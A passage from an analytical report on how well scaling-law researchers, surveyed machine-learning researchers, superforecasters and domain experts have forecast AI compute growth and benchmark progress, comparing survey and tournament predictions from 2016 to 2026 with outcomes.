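| 100,000 | 49% | 60% |

Khatri and colleagues found real cases of this kind in more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. Minor-sounding details could change the ceiling. In one setup, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.

They then combined the best choices into one recipe and tested whether the curve could forecast its results. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, and the model's results followed it closely. For a larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 hours and extended the curve to 45,000. These are real forecasts, but they reach only two to three times the compute used for fitting, while OpenAI's coding forecast reached a thousand times. They also work only for recipes that stay stable, and the test problems came from the same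 collection as the training problems.

Khatri and colleagues leave to later work the question of how the ceiling depends on pretraining compute, model size and training data. Until that is known, nobody can use their curve to predict what a laboratory would gain from a hundred times more compute spread over both stages.

Performance scales differently with inference compute, which a user can increase by letting a model try the same question many times. A model that succeeds on half of its attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it has a 1 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 63 percent chance in a thousand. *Item Response Scaling Laws* describes how, on a benchmark with many very hard questions, each question's chance of failure falls exponentially with more attempts, but the average over the whole benchmark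 improves only as a power law.

Users can also let a model reason for longer, and this interacts with its training. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, the model improved more slowly at first but approached a higher ceiling. Anyone forecasting a model's abilities therefore has to state how much compute it may use per question and how much went into each stage of its training.

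### Where the specialists' advantage ends

Scaling-law researchers have an advantage in forecasting when smaller models already succeed sometimes and the data, training recipe and test stay the same. Under those conditions, OpenAI and Meta forecast the scores of models trained with about 1,000 to 10,000 times more compute, if their own accounts are accurate. Other machine-learning researchers couldn't have done this without the same measurements.

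The advantage mostly disappears for abilities that no model has yet shown. Wei and colleagues give the example of Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing. OpenAI's researchers thought the cause might be the model's design or the way it learned from text, and suggested training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. But PaLM, a Google model with a design much like GPT-3's and about eight times the compute, later scored above chance, so the people who knew GPT-3 best had probably misjudged what would fix its failure.

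They had no successes to extrapolate from, so they had to rely on judgement. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, their judgement deserves little more trust than any other well-informed machine-learning researcher's.

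## What surveys of machine-learning researchers show

Most machine-learning researchers form their views about compute by building and testing models and reading about other people's, not by fitting scaling laws themselves. Several groups have surveyed these researchers since 2016, and a few of the survey questions concern compute directly.

### How much progress came from cheaper hardware

*2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* contains the most relevant question. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, contacted 1,634 authors from the previous year's NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. It told some of them that hardware costs had fallen 20-fold over the past ten years and asked how much less progress AI would have made if costs had fallen only fivefold. Four similar questions covered algorithms, training data, funding and researchers,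 and each respondent received three of the five at random. AI Impacts repeated the questions in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

| Imagined change over the past decade | Answers, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware costs fall fivefold, not 20-fold | 64 | 50% | 60% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 59 | 50% | 50% |
| Half the effort on training data | 71 | 40% | 50% |
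| Half the funding | 68 | 40% | 35% |
| Half the researcher effort | 71 | 30% | 25% |

Hardware also ranked first in the 2023 survey, while researcher effort and algorithms ranked last (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). But in 2016, respondents had rated algorithms as highly as hardware.

A median of 50 percent means that at least half of the respondents answered 50 or more and at least half answered 50 or less. It doesn't mean that they agreed, and in 2023 their answers to all five questions varied widely. Many answered 0 or 100 percent, which made Grace and colleagues suspect that some had misunderstood.

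The five questions also imagine changes of different sizes. In the hardware question, computing ends the decade four times as expensive as it really was, while the funding question only halves the budget. If each doubling of hardware costs removes the same share of progress, a 50 percent loss from a fourfold difference corresponds to

1 − √0.5 ≈ 29 percent

for a twofold difference. That is less than the 40 percent for funding. The same calculation for 2022 gives 37 percent, about the same as funding. Hardware's lead over funding may therefore come from the design of the question. The comparison with algorithms is fairer, because both questions roughly halve the pace of improvement.

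The medians are also not shares of the credit for progress. If the five inputs contributed separately and together accounted for all progress, the losses from halving each would add up to 50 percent. The 2016 medians add up to 210 percent. The inputs overlap, since funding pays for both hardware and researchers, and researchers need hardware to test new algorithms. The preprint takes the fairly even spread of the 2023 answers as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of progress. The overlap makes this conclusion doubtful, because if respondents also counted the benefits of hardware under funding and algorithms, the answers would look even whatever the main driver was.

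The question also leaves out developers' use of more chips, which Amodei and Hernandez found accounted for most of the growth in training compute. Because it asks about a past that didn't happen, nobody can check the answers. The answers show that researchers thought cheaper hardware had mattered a great deal, but not what researchers expected from the next hundredfold rise in compute.

### Whether scaling is enough

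In the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, Julian Michael and colleagues asked natural language processing researchers about the future of scaling. They received answers from 327 of the 6,323 people in their target population, according to the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Seventeen percent agreed that, with the compute and data that could exist this century, larger versions of established techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, respondents guessed that 47 percent would agree.

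Language researchers thought strong faith in scaling was almost three times as common as it actually was. Perhaps this was because the believers published the most talked-about results. Anyone who judges expert opinion from conferences and social media could easily make the same mistake.

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce artificial general intelligence. Of 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics, 76 percent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

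A smaller poll from October 2026 found less doubt about current methods. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers, and 52.4 percent said general intelligence needs a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. Another 19.4 percent thought current methods were enough, and 26.2 percent thought they might be. The difference isn't good evidence that opinion has moved since the AAAI survey, because the poll was small and asked different people differently worded questions.

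In all three surveys, researchers judged whether scaling is *enough*. A researcher who expects a hundred times more compute to automate most programming could still say no, on the grounds that some other problem would remain. The questions also don't specify an amount of compute, and the meaning of "current approaches" changes over time. In 2022 it mostly meant training on text, but by 2025 it could include large-scale reinforcement learning. If a system trained mainly by reinforcement learning solved every problem in language processing, the people who said no in 2022 could reasonably claim they were right.

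These answers show that only a minority of the researchers who reply to surveys expect scaling alone to produce general intelligence. How much that should count against their view depends on how well surveyed researchers have forecast before.

### How the forecasts of 2016 turned out

In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. They counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it tried. They combined the answers into a date by which each task had a 50 percent chance of being feasible. Ten years later, many of these forecasts can be compared with what happened.

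| Task | 50% date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds | Mid-2019 | Missed |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | Early 2022 | Missed |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from a video of the screen | Mid-2022 | In 2019 AlphaStar outranked 99.8 percent of players, but didn't play from video |
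| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | Mid-2024 | OpenAI's Codex wrote short functions in 2021 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | Late 2024 | Missed |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Early 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 did so on the standard set of 57 games in 2020 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | Early 2026 | In 2023 GPT-4 got the top mark in an American history exam that includes essays |
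| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | Early 2050 | In 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems |

Some of these outcomes are debatable. For example, Pluribus never entered the World Series, and the Python question specified the task partly by examples. But the errors follow a pattern, in which researchers expected robots to handle laundry and LEGO too soon and underestimated how quickly AI would manage essays, code and competition mathematics.

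The mathematics forecast was wrong by about 24 years. AI Impacts had asked half of the respondents to give probabilities for fixed dates, and they gave a median 5 percent chance of success at the Putnam within ten years. DeepSeek announced its result after nine and a half years. Its model had an advantage because the problems were already public, and it used a lot of inference compute, but it scored well above the best human score of 90. The journal version mentions an earlier sign of the same progress, the silver medal that DeepMind's AlphaProof won at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024.

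Events with a 5 percent chance sometimes happen, so one such miss proves little. Progress in essays, code and mathematics came earlier than forecast, but these aren't three independent misses, because the same kind of model was behind most of it. Researchers in 2016 probably underestimated how general that kind of model would become.

Compute may explain part of the pattern. Developers could train language models on vast amounts of existing text with ever more chips, but nobody had a comparable supply of data for robots. The survey can't show whether respondents underestimated how much compute would grow or how much it would improve AI, because they gave estimates of dates but not of compute.

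### How far views have moved

AI Impacts has asked about the automation of all tasks and of all occupations in four surveys. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of its questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts collected the answers to the fourth survey in December 2024, but the results appeared only in September 2026. The Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports the new dates.

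| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of all tasks | 50% chance of all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a survey in 2019 and published it in 2022. They invited 2,652 authors from the same two conferences as the 2016 survey, and 524 took part. Their combined date for human-level AI was 2060, but the definition and many of the questions had been reworded, so AI Impacts warns against comparing the result directly with the 2016 survey. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. That group's combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

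The forecast date for all tasks therefore hardly moved for six years, during which GPT-3's loss followed the curve that Kaplan and colleagues had published, and Hoffmann and colleagues released their formula. The date then fell by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched. Most researchers seem to have changed their minds when they saw what the new models could do, rather than when the scaling curves came out. A different mix of respondents can't easily explain the change, because although the 2023 survey covered four more publication venues, researchers from the original two gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

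Researchers had come to expect the automation of everything sooner, but when Grace and colleagues compared the 2016 forecasts for 18 single tasks with those in the later surveys, they found that the dates had moved later for 15 of them.

The newest answers were already 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. The response rate was about 10 percent. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find researchers to survey. The survey may therefore miss many of the people who work with the most compute.

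### Reasons for doubt

The answers depend heavily on the wording. The forecast date for automating all occupations logically shouldn't be later than the date for all tasks, but it was 56 years later in the newest survey and more than 60 years later in each of the earlier ones. In 2016, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates put the chance of automation within 20 years at 10 percent for all tasks and 0.01 percent for all occupations. Those who gave dates for fixed probabilities even expected machines to master all tasks in 40 years but the job of an AI researcher in 50.

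Grace and colleagues offer possible reasons for the gap. They asked about several specific jobs before asking about all occupations, and only the question on tasks included the assumption that science would continue without a major disruption. In the preprint, they add that some respondents may have pictured firms actually replacing their workers, although the question was only about what would be feasible.

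A smaller change in wording also affects the forecasts. In 2023, respondents asked when there would be a 50 percent chance that all tasks could be automated said in 17 years, on average, while those asked for probabilities for particular years gave answers that implied 34 years. It is hard to say which figure reflects what the researchers really believe. A ten-year difference between two groups of experts means little if rewording the question can shift the forecast by 17 years.

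Researchers also seem unaware of how much they disagree. In 2016, more than half of respondents said they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when machines would master all tasks. But respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected this in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. In 2023, 44 percent still answered "not much" and 10 percent answered "a lot". The language researchers who overestimated how much their colleagues believed in scaling made a similar mistake.

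AI Impacts invited people because they had published, whereas organisers of forecasting tournaments can select people for their accuracy. Only 7.6 percent of the 2023 respondents had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive. Respondents' seniority and citations made no significant difference to the date they forecast, so listening only to the most eminent researchers can't improve the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field, since they are more likely to work in it.

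AI Impacts tried to limit bias in who answered by paying respondents $50 and keeping the invitation vague. It also checked for bias by comparing a sample of those who replied with a sample of those who didn't. Most groups replied at similar rates. The largest difference was that people who worked in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

### What researchers may still know

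Grace and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that AI researchers may lack general forecasting skills, and that the effects of question wording suggest even the combined answers are not an accurate guide. But they argue that researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess, because they know the technology and have watched it progress. They add that an average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate. They recommend combining the surveys with other evidence, such as trends, economic models and the judgements of professional forecasters.

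Averaging forecasts cancels errors in opposite directions, but it can't remove an error that most of the group shares. The Putnam forecast combined the answers of 45 researchers and was still wrong by decades.

AI Impacts asked researchers how long they had worked in their own area, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, it would need another 15 years at that rate. In 2023 the median date calculated this way was 19 years away, and 60 percent of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. This method makes better use of what researchers know, because they report what they have seen and the forecast is calculated from their answers. But they still have to judge where "human level" lies, and progress in separate areas may not produce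 a machine that can do everything.

Another way to test researchers is to ask them about completed experiments in their own field. In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues collected pairs of research ideas from conference papers, such as two ways to get round a model's safety training, and asked which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. In language processing, human experts chose correctly 48.9 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. A language model that the team had trained for the task, with a tool for finding related papers, scored 64.4 percent on the same material.

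That result is discouraging, because researchers get the practice and quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skill. Their field may not be regular enough for skill to develop, since small details of an implementation can decide which method wins. Neuroscientists did better in a related test that Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues ran in 2024. The neuroscientists saw pairs of summaries of studies in their field, one with the real result and one with an altered one, and picked the real one about 63 percent of the time.

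Wen's test was hard for reasons that don't apply to every forecast. The experts couldn't run a pilot experiment, and the ideas came from published papers, so the obvious failures had mostly dropped out. The test also had only 25 participants, and it compared methods, not amounts of compute. A researcher who can't tell which of two methods will work better may still be right that a model trained with a hundred times more compute will beat a smaller one.

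## Superforecasters and specialists in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy and give participants weeks or months to think, whereas researchers who answer a survey lose nothing if they are wrong. Several tournaments since 2021 have included questions about AI, some of them about compute itself.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a website that pays its members for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems for which a model has to work out its own answers, and MMLU, an exam on which it picks each answer from a list. The other two tested whether programs could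 recognise actions in videos and classify pictures altered to mislead them.

| Benchmark | Central forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The outcomes for MATH and MMLU fell outside the ranges to which the forecasters had given 90 percent.

The MATH error was so large partly because of luck. Google published Minerva, which scored 50.3 percent, on the day the forecasts fell due. A day earlier the record was about 7 percent, and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high. But the forecasters had expected only 21 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2024 and 52 percent in 2025, so Minerva arrived about three years earlier than they had forecast. OpenAI's o1 later scored about 95 percent on a sample of the problems, nine months before the date of the 52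 percent forecast.

The Hypermind forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prize money came to about $80 per person for each benchmark, spread over four years. Hypermind's website also limited how much uncertainty they could express. Steinhardt had a second forecast without these problems, for which he had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. The MATH score reached 50.3 percent in 2022, which was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

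No machine-learning researchers had registered forecasts, so nobody can properly compare the two groups for that first year. Steinhardt was amazed that the forecasters expected more than 50 percent on MATH by 2025, and he believed he was more optimistic than most of his colleagues. When his group released the benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. He concluded that the typical researcher would have done even worse than the forecasters, which is plausible, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

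The contest also had questions about compute. According to Eli Lifland, a participant, the crowd was more confident than he was that the 3.5-month doubling in OpenAI's study would roughly continue. It also expected the largest Chinese experiments to overtake the largest American ones by 2025. Instead, compute doubled about every five months, and the largest American runs stayed well ahead. The Hypermind forecasters therefore overestimated compute, yet underestimated progress in mathematics. Methods explain part of the error on mathematics, since Google had trained Minerva on a great deal of extra mathematical text and selected its answers by a vote among many attempts at each problem.

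Steinhardt entered the next round himself, publishing forecasts in July 2022 of the best MATH and MMLU scores as of June 2023. The actual scores were 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts and well within the range he expected. The crowd at Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result fell far outside their range, even though they had a month longer and could have read Steinhardt's reasoning.

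He had also predicted where the gains would come from. He expected the MMLU gains to come mainly from scaling up, and he was right, since GPT-4 set the record without extra training for the exam. He later guessed that about 11 points of the MATH gain came from a larger model trained on more text in better proportion, and about 8 more from a training technique that he had only partly foreseen.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that in the second year machine-learning researchers had improved, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. This is a lot to conclude from two benchmarks, especially since Steinhardt, the researcher who improved most clearly, also did the ranking. Hypermind's members are also a different group from the superforecasters Tetlock's team selected.

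A participant in the Hypermind contest later said that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. His choice was honourable, but when people with inside information abstain, a public contest can miss what laboratory insiders know.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock's superforecasters took part in a larger tournament from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs ForecastBench, invited 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and related trends. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological weapons, climate change or catastrophic risk in general. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Other accounts reverse these numbers, which doesn't affect the results.

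*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first made their own forecasts on 59 questions, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the merged groups debated again and could revise their forecasts. The organisers rewarded accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For questions that nobody can check for decades, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

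*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed superforecasters' or experts' views on existential threats. The experts remained more pessimistic, especially about AI.

By mid-2025, the organisers could score 38 short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY is a test made up of questions about long passages of text.

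| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The olympiad forecasts have these Brier scores:

superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95

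domain experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84.

Both scores are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 percent would receive. They look similar, although the experts had thought the event nearly four times as likely.

The olympiad result favours the experts over the superforecasters by 8.6 / 2.3, or about 3.7 to 1. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying their ratios would give about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models, so the true figure is probably much nearer to 4 than to 65. This is some reason to prefer the experts on AI benchmarks, but far from proof.

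### Why the experts had no overall advantage

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

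Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the specialists' forecast was 60 times too high and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. The specialists' better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about their own field, and not only knowledge of it.

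Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy substantially, by about one standard deviation, but the medians were at best slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, and there was no sign that they beat trend extrapolation.

The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The no-change rule would have failed badly on AI benchmarks. On MATH, it would have given a forecast of 7 percent, but the actual score passed 50 percent less than a month into the tournament.

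Participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with how much risk they forecast by 2100, so a good short-term record was little help in deciding whose long-term views to believe.

### What forecasters expected compute to cost

Three of the tournament's questions correspond to inputs in Cotra's model of transformative AI: how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost, how cheap computing would become, and how much more efficiently researchers would train image classifiers. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the superforecasters' medians with Cotra's figures. The last column adds later estimates, most of them by Epoch AI.

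| Quantity | Superforecasters | Cotra | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $35 million by 2024 | $1 billion by 2025 | $191 million (2023), about $500 million (2025) |
| Time for that cost to double | 8.4 years | 2.5 years | About 7 months |
| FLOP per dollar | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ in 2023 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 4.1 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years since 2023 |
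| Time for better methods to halve the compute needed | 1.6 years | 2 to 3.5 years | 9 months |

The doubling and halving times are not strictly comparable because they cover different periods. Cotra's cover the years to 2100, while the later estimates cover only a few years. The superforecasters' times cover the years to 2050 for cost and price, but only to 2030 for methods.

The spending forecast was already too low when the tournament closed. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the participants were still revising their forecasts for the end of 2024, and Epoch AI put the cost at about $50 million. Stanford University's AI Index later estimated that Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, cost $191 million to train. At the superforecasters' doubling time of 8.4 years, the largest training run would cost only about $300 million by 2050. Epoch AI estimates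 that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost more than that.

Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 was too high, but it missed by less than the superforecasters' forecast did. If Grok 4 cost about half a billion dollars, her figure was double the real one, while the superforecasters' $35 million was less than a fifth of the cost of Gemini Ultra. Her short-term forecasts were further off. She thought it quite likely that a single run would cost at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and $80 million by the end of 2021, but GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million. She was allowing for larger runs that companies kept secret. In 2022, after technology shares fell, she became less confident of a billion-dollar run by 2025.

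A simple extrapolation would have done better than the superforecasters. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020. Researchers had estimated by early 2022 that training compute was doubling about every six months, which means eight doublings in four years. If compute prices halve every 4.1 years, as the superforecasters expected, the cost in 2024 is

$4.6 million × 2⁸ / 2^(4/4.1) ≈ $600 million.

This is about three times the estimate for Gemini Ultra, while the superforecasters' figure was too low by a factor of more than five. The extrapolation was closer but still quite wrong.

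The two forecasts used different methods. Cotra estimated how much a company could eventually afford. The leading companies held $50 to $100 billion in cash and were worth close to $1 trillion, and she assumed they could borrow up to half of that value. If they were convinced a project would produce transformative AI, they might spend hundreds of billions on it by 2040, including perhaps $100 billion on the final training run. Going from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 means doubling every two years and a few months. Many superforecasters started from what the largest runs cost at the time and multiplied by a modest number. This method works for quantities that change slowly, but training costs were growing several-fold a year.

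### Outdated chip prices

The superforecasters expected a dollar to buy 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2024. By 2023, Epoch AI estimated that a dollar already bought six times as much, well above the top of the superforecasters' 90 percent range, 1.5 × 10¹⁸. Some participants had used old data without realising it, and so forecast that computing would be more expensive in the future than it already was.

The question's wording explains part of the gap with Cotra. The organisers asked for a chip's retail price at release, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get, which she estimated at a factor of two to three.

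Cotra had made a similar mistake. In 2020 she estimated 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and two years later she raised the figure almost tenfold. She had based the old estimate on Nvidia's V100, although the A100 was two to three times as powerful. She had also overlooked the discounts, worth another factor of two to three, and assumed that developers used a third of a chip's peak speed when about half had become possible. Together these corrections raise the figure by a factor of 6 to 13. In her original report she had called her hardware estimates unusually unstable and said that she had interviewed no hardware experts and that talking to one could easily change her mind. A chip engineer or data-centre buyer could probably have corrected these numbers quickly.

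### The reasons they gave

The teams' summaries of their arguments show how careful people arrived at such low forecasts. One team thought training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Another extended the trend from OpenAI's 2018 study and got a cost of $200 billion by 2023 or 2024. Because that was more than even the largest companies' total budgets, the team concluded that growth had to slow. Like Lohn and Musser's version, this argument rules out only the fastest growth, and costs could still rise several-fold a year.

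Some forecasters pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google. One suggested that the recent spending had been "just researchers showing off" and that companies would soon return to more sensible budgets. Others expected spending to level off because cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the desire for bigger models. Developers instead used the savings to train much larger models, and they also increased their budgets.

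The most instructive mistake was one team's conclusion from the Chinchilla study (Hoffmann et al.) that less compute would go into models in the near term, and that "GPT-4 will likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla". The team correctly noted that the study had found existing models too large for the amount of text they were trained on, and that text was limited. But GPT-4 probably took about 34 times as much compute to train as Chinchilla. The study was about how to divide a compute budget, and gave no reason to choose a smaller one. A scaling-law researcher would probably not have made this mistake.

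Forecasters who expected higher spending mentioned competition between rich companies, rivalry between the United States and China, and the money that useful AI would bring in. The points about corporate competition and revenue look right in hindsight, and there was public evidence for them at the time. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, before GPT-3 existed. But the participants couldn't have known about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament closed.

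### Experts who changed their minds in the wrong direction

The experts first forecast much higher training costs than the superforecasters did. After the discussions, the experts lowered their forecasts a lot, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. Hadshar gives final medians for 2024 of $60 million for the experts and $35 million for the superforecasters. Talking to superforecasters seems to have made the experts less accurate on this question. On existential risks, by contrast, neither group moved much. Experts in other fields may have deferred to people with proven records on a subject they knew little about, but nobody has tested this.

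Only five or six AI specialists answered the compute questions, too few to analyse separately. The expert medians come from 14 to 21 people, about a third of whom specialised in subjects such as nuclear weapons or climate change. The tournament therefore provides very little evidence of how well machine-learning researchers or chip engineers would have forecast compute.

It also can't separate two possible causes of the low AI forecasts. The superforecasters expected much less compute than developers went on to use. They might have forecast the benchmarks well if they had known how large the next models would be, or they might have underestimated those models anyway. The Hypermind crowd of 2021 overestimated compute growth and still underestimated progress on MATH, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. The organisers could have found out by asking for forecasts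 that assumed a particular amount of compute.

These errors affect the dates that models derive from compute. Cotra's model gives a median date for transformative AI of about 2090 instead of 2050 when it uses the superforecasters' medians for cost, prices and efficiency and leaves everything else unchanged, including the amount of compute required. A similar model that Epoch AI published in 2023, based on scaling laws, gives a median of 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'. In both models, spending growth caused more of the difference than any other input. Epoch AI had assumed growth of 34 to 91 percent a year, and the superforecasters 6 to 11 percent.

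The superforecasters would have rejected both results. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI, which they defined as growth of more than 15 percent in the world economy within a single year, was 3.75 percent by 2070. Cotra's model with their own inputs gives about 35 percent. They also gave a probability of 3 percent for such growth by 2100, which is inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts were even less consistent, with 16 percent by 2070 and 10 percent by 2100. Both groups had spent months on these subjects, but their answers still depended on how the question was asked.

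### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect progress too soon. A later analysis found that Metaculus had a worse Brier score on some of its AI questions than on its questions overall, but a worse score can come from either overestimating or underestimating progress.

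Recent forecasts a year ahead have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts in a survey with the actual results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40 percent and the best score was 40.7. The best score before the survey had been 2 percent, or 24 percent counting OpenAI's newly announced o3. The median was also about right for RE-Bench and fairly close for SWE-bench Verified. On OSWorld, a test of simple tasks on a computer, the median forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6. The largest error was on the hacking exercises in Cybench, where the median forecast was 62 percent and the best score was 82.

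These respondents did better than the forecasters of 2021 and 2022, but they had a shorter horizon to predict and, on FrontierMath, could start from a very recent jump in scores. When they missed by a wide margin, their forecasts were again too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute followed its tournament with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has asked AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters for predictions every month since 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers the round that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent almost as soon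 as the survey ended, about five years earlier than expected.

The error is less serious than it sounds, because the section had only 15 problems and a little luck moves the score by many points. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that GPT-5.2 had therefore added only two problems to what models could already do. The institute still concludes that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and the result fits the pattern on MATH and MMLU.

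Forecasts also varied widely around the median. The most optimistic quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 percent by 2030. If some panelists are consistently right on such questions, the institute will be able to identify them, which isn't possible in a survey of anonymous researchers. On most questions the experts and superforecasters give similar answers, and where they differ, the experts usually expect more progress, as they did in 2022.

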